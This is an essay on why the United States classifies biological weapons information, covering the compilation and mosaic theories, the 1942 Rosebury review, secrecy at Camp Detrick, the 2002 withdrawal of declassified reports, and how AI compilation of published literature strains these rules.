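# Why knowledge of biological weapons production is classified, and what changes when AI can reconstruct parts of it

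## What is classified about biological weapons, and why

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or toxins that living things produce, to harm people, animals or crops. Several states worked on them in the twentieth century. The United States ran an offensive programme from the 1940s until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969, and the Soviet Union ran a much larger one that continued after the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Governments still keep some of the reports, test results and production records from these programmes secret.

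The science surrounding biological weapons is mostly public. Microbiologists publish their results, textbooks teach standard laboratory technique, and researchers deposit genetic sequences in open databases. Much of what a weapons scientist of the 1950s needed to know about bacteria was also useful for making vaccines and antibiotics. Since anyone can read the foundations of this knowledge, it is not obvious what governments achieve by classifying the rest. AI has made the question more pressing, because systems that search, combine and explain published work on request might reconstruct part of what the classified files contain without access to them.

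### How the United States classifies information

Classification is a government's formal decision to keep information it owns or controls secret, with legal penalties for unauthorized disclosure. American officials classify information under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that supervises the system, issued new appeal procedures under it (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026). Congress has left classification almost entirely to the president, as Lauren Harper complained in September 2026 (*It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Knight First Amendment Institute). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute.

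Under the order an official may classify something only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates have it, and they may delegate it in writing.
- The United States government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, the last of which is "the development, production, or use of weapons of mass destruction".
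- The official judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A document is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause "damage," Secret if it is expected to cause "serious damage," and Top Secret if it is expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage." An official who has significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified.

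Few people make these original decisions. Far more do derivative classification, which means copying, summarising or quoting material that is already secret and carrying its markings over, or applying a written guide that lists what to mark. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand such guides in use when President Obama signed the order. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. So whether a paragraph about a pathogen is secret often depends on a judgement that somebody else made years before.

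For biology, the condition about ownership matters most. The order defines "information" as knowledge that the United States government owns, controls, produces or pays others to produce for it. This doesn't cover the work of a virologist who uses private money in a private laboratory, however alarming the result. If government contractors or grantees produce something they believe needs classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Even then, officials may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", a phrase the order doesn't define. They may classify a compilation, a collection of separately harmless items that together reveal something sensitive, but the test of ownership or control still applies. By contrast, US law treats nuclear weapons information as secret whoever produces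 it.

Formally, no information may stay classified indefinitely. Records of permanent historical value open automatically at the end of the twenty-fifth year unless an agency obtains an exemption, and weapons of mass destruction are one of the nine permitted grounds. At 25 years, this ground covers anything that would assist in the development, production or use of such weapons. At 50 years, it normally narrows to their "key design concepts". At 75 years, the record opens unless the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials, approves a further exemption for specific information. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* adds that an agency must define each exemption narrowly and that the record opens if the panel does not approve the exemption. A report from 1969, the last year of the American offensive programme, could therefore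 stay closed until the end of 2044 without a further exemption of this kind. How much production knowledge qualifies past 50 years is less certain, because the order does not define "key design concepts" and the phrase suits a bomb better than a process for handling living organisms.

Other countries have different laws on state secrets and research. The United Kingdom also has three classification levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, but Official covers most routine government work, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes certain damaging disclosures a crime. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that Germany's constitution protects freedom of research and that many states presume scientific research should not be classified. In the United States, a 1985 Reagan administration policy made the same presumption for fundamental research.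 When a result has seemed too dangerous to leave unrestricted, governments have used classification or export controls, but critics have called both poorly suited to biology.

### The case for secrecy

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, so other states can watch and guard the material. Biological weapons have fewer such chokepoints. Most pathogens occur in nature, and the equipment is dual-use, as suitable for vaccine makers and hospital laboratories as for a weapons programme. In presenting his book *Living Weapons* on the website Rorotoko, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz describes how far civilian, defensive and offensive work overlap in their materials, equipment and knowledge, and how much this weakens inspection and arms control. Because materials and equipment are so hard to police, a lack of know-how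 is a larger part of what prevents those who want a biological weapon from making one.

Historical research supports this. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined past programmes, including the American, Soviet and South African ones and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that turned to terrorism. Collecting the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success in any of them. Results depended on how leaders organised the work, managed the staff and let people learn from one another. Scholars who reviewed her later book of the same name largely accepted the argument (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). One of them, Philip Egert, stressed that nuclear materials behave predictably while living organisms change and react to handling, so a biological weapons programme depends more on experience than a nuclear one.

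Much of that experience is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing. Some of it could be written down but in practice passes only between people who work side by side, and some can't be put into words at all. When Aum Shinrikyo moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, it lost tacit knowledge and its efforts failed again. Both superpowers also suffered delays and repeated failures when they shifted work between sites and teams. Kathleen Vogel's study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, concludes that a militarily useful biological weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

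This finding both supports and weakens the case for secrecy. If know-how is the barrier, governments have good reason to guard it. But if much of that know-how is never written down, releasing classified documents would help an outsider less than officials fear. A sensible middle position is to protect a production record in proportion to the trial and error it would spare a reader. Lewis and colleagues reason similarly when they compare hazardous knowledge to a puzzle. A single piece is less dangerous while many others are missing, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most dangerous to give away.

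The height of the barrier is open to dispute. Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in the roundtable, objected that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines when a programme has succeeded. A programme that falls short by military standards can still be capable of a catastrophe. The Soviet programme was still struggling to produce a proper battlefield weapon in 1979, when anthrax leaked from its plant at Sverdlovsk. Hymans wrote that the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been different.

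Secrecy is also reversible, unlike publication. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the underlying problem, defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, or in a general idea whose details a capable reader could work out. Pointing to a potent possibility can also help an adversary, even if every fact about it is already in print, because the adversary must find the promising options among countless ways to do harm. By this argument, a government can have grounds to withhold its own assessment of published science, since readers could learn from it which parts of the literature matter.

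Two other reasons for classification have less to do with production. Defensive research finds weaknesses, such as a threat that existing vaccines or detectors would miss, and an attacker could exploit a published weakness. The order therefore lists vulnerabilities as a separate category. It also lists intelligence sources separately, and these are especially valuable in this field because biological programmes are so hard to observe. Koblentz recalls that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activities before the 2003 invasion turned out to be wrong. A government with a good source inside a foreign programme will not want to publish a report detailed enough to expose that source.

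Finally, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Because the same microbe may be used for a vaccine or a weapon, Article I prohibits agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article III forbids members to help anyone else manufacture or acquire such weapons, and a government would struggle to reconcile publishing its old production files with that obligation. The Convention does not require classification, though, and Article X encourages openness by committing members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

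### What secrecy costs

Defenders need hazardous knowledge too. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to avoid helping an attacker. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their tests contradicted the report that existing antitoxins were ineffective. The researchers withheld the sequence voluntarily, but classification restricts access in the same way and usually for much longer.

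Secrecy can also hide wrongdoing. This danger is real enough that the Obama administration's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. South Africa's covert programme under apartheid is the worst example in this literature. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers it a failure, but Hymans notes that it did what it was asked to do, which was to develop assassination weapons for death squads linked to the regime.

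To other states, secret defensive work looks much like secret offensive work. Soviet officials believed that American biodefence research was a cover for weapons development, and this belief helped sustain their own programme. For that reason, some specialists want governments to be more open about what they do. In a collection of essays from NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane list greater transparency as one of three ways to dissuade states from pursuing biological weapons. Governments can disclose which laboratories exist and what they are for without disclosing methods, so this is a stronger argument against secret programmes than against secret production records.

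Systems of secrecy also tend to grow. Officials risk more by releasing too much than by classifying too much. The appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO attributes over half of them to agencies that missed their deadlines. In November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the defence department's need for new tools to handle its growing volume of classified material. The department has also proposed legislation that would let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. This growth is not specific to biology, but it makes a secret marking weaker evidence of real danger.

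Trying to conceal an idea may even draw attention to it, because, as Bostrom observes, an adversary who discovers the effort may conclude that the idea is valuable. Public alarm can have the same effect. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies repeatedly said such weapons were easy to make.

Secrecy raised the costs of the Soviet programme and hurt its science. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme comprised five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under civilian cover, some of them within Biopreparat, an ostensibly commercial pharmaceutical concern. For nearly two decades it violated the Convention that Moscow had signed. Hiding such a large programme was expensive, and secrecy also restricted what colleagues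 could tell one another. Combined with rigid planning, shortages and political interference, it pushed staff to follow the "correct" procedure and sometimes to fake results. Iraq's smaller programme, also covert, drove out professional scientists in favour of party loyalists.

Yet despite its secrecy, the Soviet programme produced anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons. Hymans suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may have partly sheltered its scientists from Moscow. The safer conclusion is that concealment made the work slower, more expensive and worse without stopping it. The treaty's lack of formal inspections tends to obscure this benefit of a ban, which makes weapons programmes less productive by driving them underground.

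### Where AI enters

Two kinds of AI system raise different problems for classification. A language model is trained on text, and it answers questions and carries out tasks in words. It can collect scattered publications, reconcile them and explain them to a beginner, so the worry is that it could reconstruct classified information or give a novice some of the guidance that would otherwise have to come from an experienced colleague. A biological AI model is trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, and it predicts or designs biological molecules. Its output may be new to everyone, in which case officials have no existing secret to protect.

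Researchers measure the practical effect as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with only other sources, such as the internet. The baseline matters because so much biology is public, so a model that repeats a textbook provides little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. In January 2024, George Mason University (2024) summarized the view of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches there, that AI did not overcome the knowledge barrier because new tools require new expertise. Her judgement was about the systems of the time, and experiments have since tested the question.

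Before today's language models existed, Lewis and colleagues argued that the danger of a piece of information depends on who might misuse it. Sharing easily discovered facts adds little risk when the potential misusers are a few sophisticated adversaries, who probably know those facts already or will soon find them. The risk is greater when the potential misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never find even these facts alone. Capable language models will matter most for people with little training, because they make such facts easier to obtain for anyone who can phrase a question.

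Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or commissioned. Suppose a company trains a model at its own expense on published papers, and the model's answers, taken together, come close to the contents of a Secret report. The report stays classified, but the answers don't meet that condition, so no official can classify them under the order, whatever damage they might do.

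## The 1942 review of open literature that was held back until 1947

In 1942 Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist at Columbia University, did by hand something close to what the hypothetical model does in that example. With Elvin Kabat, a biochemist at Columbia, and Martin Boldt, a medical student, he reviewed the published literature and wrote an assessment of bacteria as weapons. None of the three had access to secret information. The paper was 40,000 words long, according to Time (1947), and was not published for five years.

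Rosebury (1949) later told the story in a book for general readers. Early in 1942 he could find no sign that anyone in the United States was taking the possibility of a germ attack seriously. He discussed it with fellow members of the American Association of Scientific Workers, a group that wanted the war effort to make fuller use of scientists, and then obtained authorisation to write a technical analysis. He didn't know that the War Department had taken up the question the previous autumn. At its request, the National Academy of Sciences had appointed a committee, which delivered a secret report in February 1942. Seven years later, all but one paragraph of that report was still secret. Rosebury's group, outsiders working from library sources, sent their analysis to the National Research Council, the Academy's advisory arm, on 8 June 1942.

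Nobody needed to classify the outsiders' version, because its authors promised to keep it secret for the duration of the war. Time described it as much too thorough for general circulation in wartime. All three authors soon joined the government's programme, which gave them another reason to keep quiet. Rosebury called the promise voluntary, but the War Department seems to have had some say in when it ended. The catalogue of the National Library of Medicine's *Theodor Rosebury Papers* lists his correspondence with the department, from 1942 to 1946, about the delayed publication. The review appeared in a scientific journal in May 1947. The authors had not updated it, so it contained nothing learned in the wartime programme.

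The delay probably had little effect on the enemy. Germany and Japan both had biological weapons projects, but George Merck, the pharmaceutical executive who led the American effort, reported in January 1946 that they had lagged behind the Allies. Nothing suggests that they lagged because they lacked a literature review. Rosebury argued that anyone able to follow the technical literature could have compiled one, and that every civilised country had such people. He had an interest in saying so, since he was defending his decision to publish, but Merck had already announced in his official report that many countries, large and small, could develop such weapons without vast expense.

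### Secrecy and publication at Camp Detrick

The programme Rosebury joined had its main research centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland, which the Army began building in 1943. Military secrecy shocked microbiologists, who were used to publishing their results and posting cultures to one another. In the early days each newly cleared scientist received a copy of the 1917 Espionage Act to read and sign. Everything the staff wrote, even if it was harmless, was secret until a reviewer with both a clearance and the right expertise released it. Rosebury complained in 1949 that, however pointless the secrecy, he couldn't even mention secret research to a colleague unless he knew that someone had published it.

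The rules bound only the people inside the system. Research done elsewhere was not "born secret", as nuclear weapons information became under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In late 1944, Detrick's plant scientists, who were studying chemicals that might destroy enemy crops, heard that a group at the Department of Agriculture had unknowingly repeated some of their work and was about to publish it. They couldn't warn the group off because the existence of their project was secret. They protested as much over credit as over security, while the Army wanted to keep militarily useful results out of print.

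Detrick's scientific advisers dealt with the problem through a system of voluntary censorship. Journal editors could send a submitted paper to a National Research Council committee of experts for advice on whether to hold it until after the war. The advisers contacted the would-be authors and the editors most likely to receive the paper, and it did not appear. Under today's order, officials could have considered classifying the work outright, since government employees had done it. In 1944 a request was enough, because the editors and advisers belonged to the same small professional community, and everyone accepted that there was an emergency and expected it to end.

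The affair also showed that secrecy was less effective in active fields such as plant hormones or antibiotics, where civilian scientists were likely to reach the same results on their own. Few people outside Detrick had reason to study the large-scale growth of dangerous microbes, so the programme soon knew far more about it than anyone else.

As the war was ending, scientists with two years of unpublished work began to worry about their careers. The National Academies' archived files on biological warfare include one, dated 1944 to 1945, on reviewing research papers for permission to publish. Advisers considered asking editors to record when they received a paper, so that its author could prove priority later, but this would have meant telling editors things they were not cleared to know. They also considered having the Academy collect the papers itself, but it had too few cleared experts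 to judge them.

Staff therefore rushed to publish once the government had revealed the programme in January 1946. Over the next two years reviewers cleared 146 papers and one monograph, by Rosebury. These open publications came to 1,314 pages, about a quarter of the 5,132 pages of special reports that Detrick staff had written by early 1947. Published pages on antibiotics outnumbered secret ones two to one. Staff had also written 449 pages of reports on production and munitions, but they published nothing on those subjects. Page counts are a crude measure of what was released, since the best-prepared groups published most, but the reviewers seem to have cleared a good deal of the biology while withholding how to make and deliver a weapon.

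This liberal period was short. By late 1947 officials saw the programme as a political embarrassment, and over the next two years Detrick's scientists published fewer than half as many papers. Ira Baldwin, the camp's former scientific director, recalled that even the initials "BW" were Top Secret, as were some documents the government had already made public. He and other advisers lobbied for looser rules, mainly to help recruitment. They thought a full programme would need 500 to 600 technically trained people, and microbiologists could easily find work at universities and public health laboratories that let them publish. Detrick, with a budget in the low millions, could not offer them the kind of secret journals and conferences that nuclear physicists had.

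The military largely accepted the argument. From the Korean War until the offensive programme ended in 1969, Detrick typically published between 55 and 80 papers a year. Of the 1,202 people named on a Detrick paper between 1946 and 1971, nearly half appeared only once, while 21 scientists appeared on more than half of the papers. Many researchers found the clearance process seriously frustrating and were lucky to get through it more than once.

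Secrecy also made the programme's scientific claims hard to challenge. Many microbiologists doubted that biological weapons would work as well as their advocates said. One advocate, Walter Nungester, dismissed them partly because they had not seen the Top Secret evidence. In 1949 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned would-be critics that the military programme held "the ace" in any such debate.

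The secrecy system controlled documents better than it controlled what readers could infer. In 1942, William Hagan of Cornell University remarked that most of his papers would interest nobody if red "SECRET" stamps did not draw attention to them. Scientists avoided having to classify their letters by leaving out the names of diseases and writing of the "material" that a colleague worked with. Any bacteriologist who knew that colleague's published papers could guess which disease they meant.

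### Can a government classify a collection of public facts?

Rosebury's 1949 book depended on inferences of the same kind. He had about 150 technical papers from Detrick, and the address was the only visible connection most of them had with weapons. He supposed that any foreign agent would read them with special interest because of the address. He combined them with official statements and the 1942 review, and he insisted that every fact in the book came from unrestricted published sources.

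American intelligence agencies and courts call this the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court compared modern intelligence gathering to constructing a mosaic, in which thousands of innocuous pieces of information together show how an unseen whole must operate. If an adversary can learn a secret this way, officials have a reason to protect a compilation even when they have released all the information in it.

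Under Executive Order 13526's rule on compilations, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together the items reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards and that the items don't reveal separately. The wording is the same as in the previous order, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2008. Officials must be able to identify what the combination reveals, so they can't classify a collection for its size alone. The usual tests of damage and ownership still apply. In July 2008 the Navy told its classifiers to consider the rule more often because of the volume of data on its networks. The Federation objected that such judgements are even more subjective than ordinary classification and so are open to misuse.

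The fullest case against the practice comes from inside the system. Arvin Quist, a professional declassifier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, set it out in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which he first prepared for the Department of Energy in 1991. His argument concerns what he calls true compilations, in which the compiler has only gathered and arranged existing items, as a clerk might. It runs roughly as follows:

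1. Secrecy is costly, so officials should classify only what they can actually keep from an adversary.
2. By leaving an item unclassified, they have decided that they need not keep it from an adversary.
3. An adversary who can get every item can put them together without help.
4. Classifying the government's own compilation therefore protects nothing. It costs money, and it damages the credibility of the markings on real secrets.

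This is based on what classification specialists call the keystone principle, which is that nobody should be able to divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares the secret to a picture cut into a puzzle. If the released pieces show the whole picture, whoever released them made a mistake, and the remedy is to classify at least one important piece.

Quist also argues that because an unclassified item does no damage when released, a collection of them does none either, since zeros add up to zero. This is much less convincing, because harm need not add up in that way. Either half of a safe's combination is useless by itself, but the two together open the safe. Quist answers that such cases involve an association between items, which he accepts as a proper ground for classification. But the order also uses the word "association", so he and the order are closer in principle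 than they first appear. Neither supports classifying a collection merely for being large. They differ over the remedy, since the order lets officials protect the collection as a whole, whereas Quist would have them go back and protect one of its items.

His practical objections are harder to answer. Some classification guides have treated individual inventory reports as unclassified but a "substantially complete" set of them as secret, without specifying how many reports make a set substantially complete. Quist cites a hypothetical case where the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, which leaves it unclear how to classify a list of 23 locations, or of 499.

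Courts have still usually deferred to the government. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for any single unit were unclassified. The trial judge ordered their release, reasoning much as Quist does that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision after three generals swore that the Army had always treated the information as secret. By then the Army had changed its regulation to make each unit's ratings Confidential, which is the remedy Quist recommends. In a 1987 case, an appeals court accepted the compilation theory but wanted to know how many entries in a classified defence bulletin also appeared in a catalogue that any public library could hold.

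The Army could reverse its decision on the ratings because it owned them. In biology, most of the pieces are journal articles, many written abroad, that the government neither owns nor controls, so no official can retroactively classify the one that supplies the last missing information. That rules out Quist's remedy and strengthens his claim that secrecy is futile.

### Labour, judgement and official approval

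One reply to Quist is that compiling is hard work. A government that publishes a finished compilation saves its adversaries that work, and states have long classified scientific data for this reason, even when a rival could eventually produce the same data. Quist considers an exception for compilations that took substantial effort, and notes that Manhattan Project officials used a guideline of 15 person-years of work when considering what to declassify. He rejects the exception because the principle protects only work that needs scientific skill, and compiling needs none. He also points out that most American courts do not grant copyright for the labour of compiling. The comparison with copyright is weak because secrecy is meant to slow an adversary down, not to settle who deserves to profit from a work, and a year of clerical work slows an adversary as surely as a year of experiments.

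Quist agrees with his critics that compiling can also take judgement. An expert who selects the reliable results from a mass of doubtful ones, or comments on their accuracy, adds something that was not in the sources. Officials may classify that addition if it is sensitive by itself or in combination with the rest. Rosebury, Kabat and Boldt's paper was this kind of work, a critical analysis. If they had written it under government contract, Quist's rule would not have exempted it from classification.

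A third consideration is who compiled the information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally treats compilations of unclassified information as unclassified, but it makes exceptions where the fact that a collection is complete, or that it represents an official evaluation, is itself sensitive. As Bostrom's argument implies, an adversary can learn from an official list where to look. Rosebury's use of his sources supports this. He thought four brief official statements left out more than they included, yet he ranked them above all his other sources because they were official. Even the order of a list can be informative. In 1978 a federal judge let the National Security Council withhold the unclassified titles of its policy memoranda when they were in chronological order, but left open a later request for the same titles in "scrambled" sequence.

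### When compiling becomes cheap

A language model can search and arrange published work much faster than a person can, though how well it does this in biology has to be tested. This speed weakens the argument from labour most. A yardstick of 15 person-years makes sense only while the work takes people years. If an adversary can produce a similar compilation within a week, the government gains very little by hiding its own.

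The change matters more for some adversaries than for others. Quist had in mind foreign states with trained analysts, and so did Rosebury when he wrote of competent people in every civilised country. States always had enough staff to compile the open literature. For someone working alone with little training, the size and difficulty of that literature were a real obstacle, one that had nothing to do with classification. AI lowers this obstacle by making compilation easier, even if no one gains access to government files. Quist's third step, that an adversary can put the pieces together without help, was true of a few well-staffed governments in 1942, and it becomes true of many more people. His conclusion that classification is futile then applies to more cases, but it is less reassuring, because he assumed that whoever released the pieces had judged them safe in an adversary's hands.

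The strength of the argument from judgement depends on how good the models are. Quist's distinction between clerical gathering and expert selection assumes that expertise is scarce, but a model that chooses among sources and comments on them does more than clerical work. If its choices are sound, the reader gets with almost no effort what Rosebury's group supplied in 1942. If they are often wrong, an expert may notice but a beginner probably won't, so judgement remains a barrier for beginners, who gain most from the saved labour. In either case, the order doesn't cover a compilation that someone makes privately from public sources. Nuclear law, on its face, reaches further, and the government tested that reach in 1979 against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

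Official approval of an assessment remains valuable, and may become more so. Someone who can generate a dozen plausible assessments in an afternoon still doesn't know which is right. Weapons programmes settled such questions by experiment, and reading can't recover findings that were never published, such as those in Detrick's reports on production. A government that checked a model's answers against its old files would therefore have good reason to classify the results of that check, even if every answer came from public sources, because they would show a reader which answers to trust.

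## The withdrawal of 6,600 declassified reports in 2002

Officials had declassified many of the American programme's reports from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, including some on production, and at the start of 2002 the government was still selling them. The Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon agency, held the reports, and the National Technical Information Service, part of the Commerce Department, sold copies to anyone who ordered one. According to the Associated Press' *Germ documents debated* (2002), agencies released more sensitive papers to people who asked under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

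It isn't clear when each report was declassified, but from 1995 agencies were under general pressure to release records. An order that President Clinton signed that year led them to declassify more than a billion pages in about a decade, almost four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). The system allowed for some mistakes, partly because most secrets become less dangerous with age. It is safer to assume this of a diplomatic cable than of a production method, which may still work when the report describing it is 40 years old.

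In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected at least 18 people in the United States and killed five. The Bush administration soon took material about weapons and national vulnerabilities off government websites, but the old reports remained on sale. On 13 January 2002, William Broad reported on the front page of the New York Times that hundreds of them were available. Harry Dangerfield, a retired Army colonel who was preparing a study for the military, told the paper that more than 200 were cookbooks for turning germs into weapons and that he wanted the government to reclassify them. Tom Ridge, the director of homeland security, hinted the same day at new restrictions. But John Marburger, who ran the White House science office, said the reports reflected a biology almost 50 years old, and "It's not clear to me how useful they are."

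Late that month the government began to withdraw the reports without announcing it, and researchers found out when they tried to order copies. *U.S. Tightening Rules on Keeping Scientific Secrets* (Broad, 2002) reports that 6,619 had been withdrawn by mid-February. Most dealt with producing biological and chemical weapons, and some were modern reports that officials had judged to contain no secrets. The Pentagon agency promised that panels of scientists would decide whether the reports should go back on sale or become secret again. Steven Garfinkel, who had recently retired as head of the Information Security Oversight Office, thought the withdrawal unusual because the reports were all already in the public domain.

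Officials could stop selling the reports, but they couldn't reclassify them. President Reagan's executive order had allowed reclassification under certain conditions, and agencies had done so many times. President Clinton's order, still in force in early 2002, prohibited it once the government had officially released the information, as *Do Declassified Bioweapon Documents Pose a Threat?* (2002) explained in Secrecy News, Steven Aftergood's newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The reports therefore remained unclassified, and the classification rules did not stop anyone who had already bought one from lending or photocopying it.

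### The White House memorandum

On 19 March 2002 Card (2002), in *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction*, told every federal agency to review how it protected such information and to report within 90 days. Andrew Card was the president's chief of staff. One official called his memorandum "a direct result" of Broad's January article, according to Secrecy News' *White House Issues Guidance on Safeguarding Info* (2002). It covered any government information, "regardless of its age", that might help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Guidance from the Information Security Oversight Office and the Justice Department, attached to the memorandum, dealt with three kinds of information:

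- **Still classified.** Agencies should keep it classified. If it was more than 25 years old, they should use the exemption for weapons of mass destruction to stop it from opening automatically.
- **Unclassified or declassified, but never officially released.** If it could help someone develop or use such weapons, agencies should classify or reclassify it, however old it was.
- **Sensitive but unclassified.** This meant information related to homeland security that might not meet the standards for classification. Agencies should decide case by case whether to protect it, weigh the benefits of open scientific exchange, and consider every applicable exemption when someone requested it.

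The memorandum's strictest provisions did not cover the 6,619 reports that had prompted it. The reports were no longer classified, and the instruction to reclassify unreleased information did not apply because the government had sold them openly. They fell into the third category, which gave officials no power to classify anything. The guidance directed agencies to two exemptions in particular, one for internal personnel rules and practices and the other for trade secrets and confidential business information. Neither obviously describes a 1950s weapons report. The strictest provisions applied instead to files the public had never seen, which made some sense because secrecy could still protect those files.

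President Bush changed the rule on reclassification in March 2003. An agency could now reclassify information it had officially released, but only if its head or deputy head personally decided in writing that national security required it, the agency promptly told the Information Security Oversight Office, and the information could be "reasonably recovered". When the office began its audit in January 2006, no agency had reported using the power. The recovery condition would have been hard to meet for reports that the government had sold freely to the public. Officials had a better chance when they ordered depository libraries around the country to destroy a recent government CD-ROM on American water resources, because they knew which libraries had received it.

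The phrase "sensitive but unclassified" was older than the memorandum, but no statute defined it. *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* (Knezo, 2003), a study for Congress, lists the meanings that agencies had given it. Navy guidance applied it to all business conducted within the federal government, and the Interior Department applied it to all its unclassified computer systems. A commission on government secrecy had complained in 1997 that virtually any agency employee could decide what information to protect under this label. Only an official with formal authority can classify information, and that official must be able to identify the harm its disclosure could cause.

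### The dispute over vague categories

Few people defended the sale of weapons manuals. Ronald Atlas, president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, said that how-to manuals should not be in circulation. Robert Rich, who led a federation of biological societies, wanted papers on making weapons of mass destruction promptly removed. They disagreed with officials mainly about how far controls should extend beyond such papers. Atlas thought information that could also help protect public health should be released, and he doubted that the recall had separated it from the manuals. George Smith, a microbiologist who wrote about security policy, pointed out that nobody could judge a report by its title, however inflammatory, and suggested that people with detailed practical experience should read the reports.

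Aftergood argued in Secrecy News that "cookbook" was a misleading word, because making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge that a technical report can't easily convey. The same issue carried a better argument for withdrawal, from Gerald Epstein of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. He conceded that controls would probably not stop a sophisticated adversary, but thought they could make attempts by less capable or less committed people harder and more visible. By this reasoning, officials could justify removing a report even if some buyers kept their copies, provided that a beginner would then struggle to find one.

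Microbiologists had particular reason to worry that the controls would reach their journals. The White House had asked their society to limit potentially dangerous information in the 11 it published, and one proposal was to cut the experimental details that other laboratories need to repeat a result. Atlas told Broad that this "takes apart the whole foundation of science." Abigail Salyers, the society's president, argued that information was the best defence against anthrax or any other infectious disease. The society did introduce its own review of papers on the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely, and by January 2003 it had reportedly asked for changes to only one paper.

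In October 2002 the presidents of the three National Academies, which advise the government on science, engineering and medicine, issued a joint statement accepting that strategic secrets needed protection. But they asked the government to reaffirm that basic research would stay unclassified, as a 1985 policy presumed, and to avoid poorly defined categories such as "sensitive but unclassified". They warned that vague criteria leave scientists and enforcement officials unsure what is allowed, which stifles research and eventually weakens national security.

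Open-government groups were more worried about abuse. Aftergood and Kelly (2002), in *Making Sense of Information Restrictions After September 11*, called the category "bad policy because no one knows what it means." An agency might find a document sensitive because it was embarrassing, or because it would interest a congressional committee. They proposed that officials ask three questions before withholding anything:

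1. Is the information already public, or can a reader easily deduce it? If so, there is no valid reason to withhold it.
2. Is there a specific reason to think terrorists could use it, and does it also have beneficial uses?
3. Is there a specific reason why the public should know it, for example to force action on an environmental hazard?

They accepted that a detailed account of how to prepare anthrax for use as a weapon should be withdrawn, but not that every document with "anthrax" in its title should be. For disputed cases, they wanted an appeals panel outside the agency concerned, modeled on the panel that hears declassification appeals, which had ruled against its own member agencies in 80 percent of cases. But their first question is hard to apply to the withdrawn reports. A report that the government has sold is public in one sense, but someone who doesn't own a copy may still find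 it hard to get.

The administration made some concessions on research. In May 2002 the Pentagon dropped a draft directive on defence-funded science after bitter opposition from universities, according to Secrecy News' *Pentagon Withdraws Proposed Research Controls* (2002). In October Marburger told a House committee that the new controls on homeland security information would not necessarily cover research results. The category itself remained, and when the National Security Archive, a private research institute at George Washington University, later surveyed federal agencies about their controls on unclassified information, it could not establish how many employees used them or how much they had withheld.

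### What became of the reports

It is unclear what happened to the 6,619 reports. In February 2002 the Pentagon agency could not say when its expert panels would finish, and the panels do not seem to have published any conclusions. Scholars could still request individual reports under the Freedom of Information Act, though Garfinkel expected "purposeful delays".

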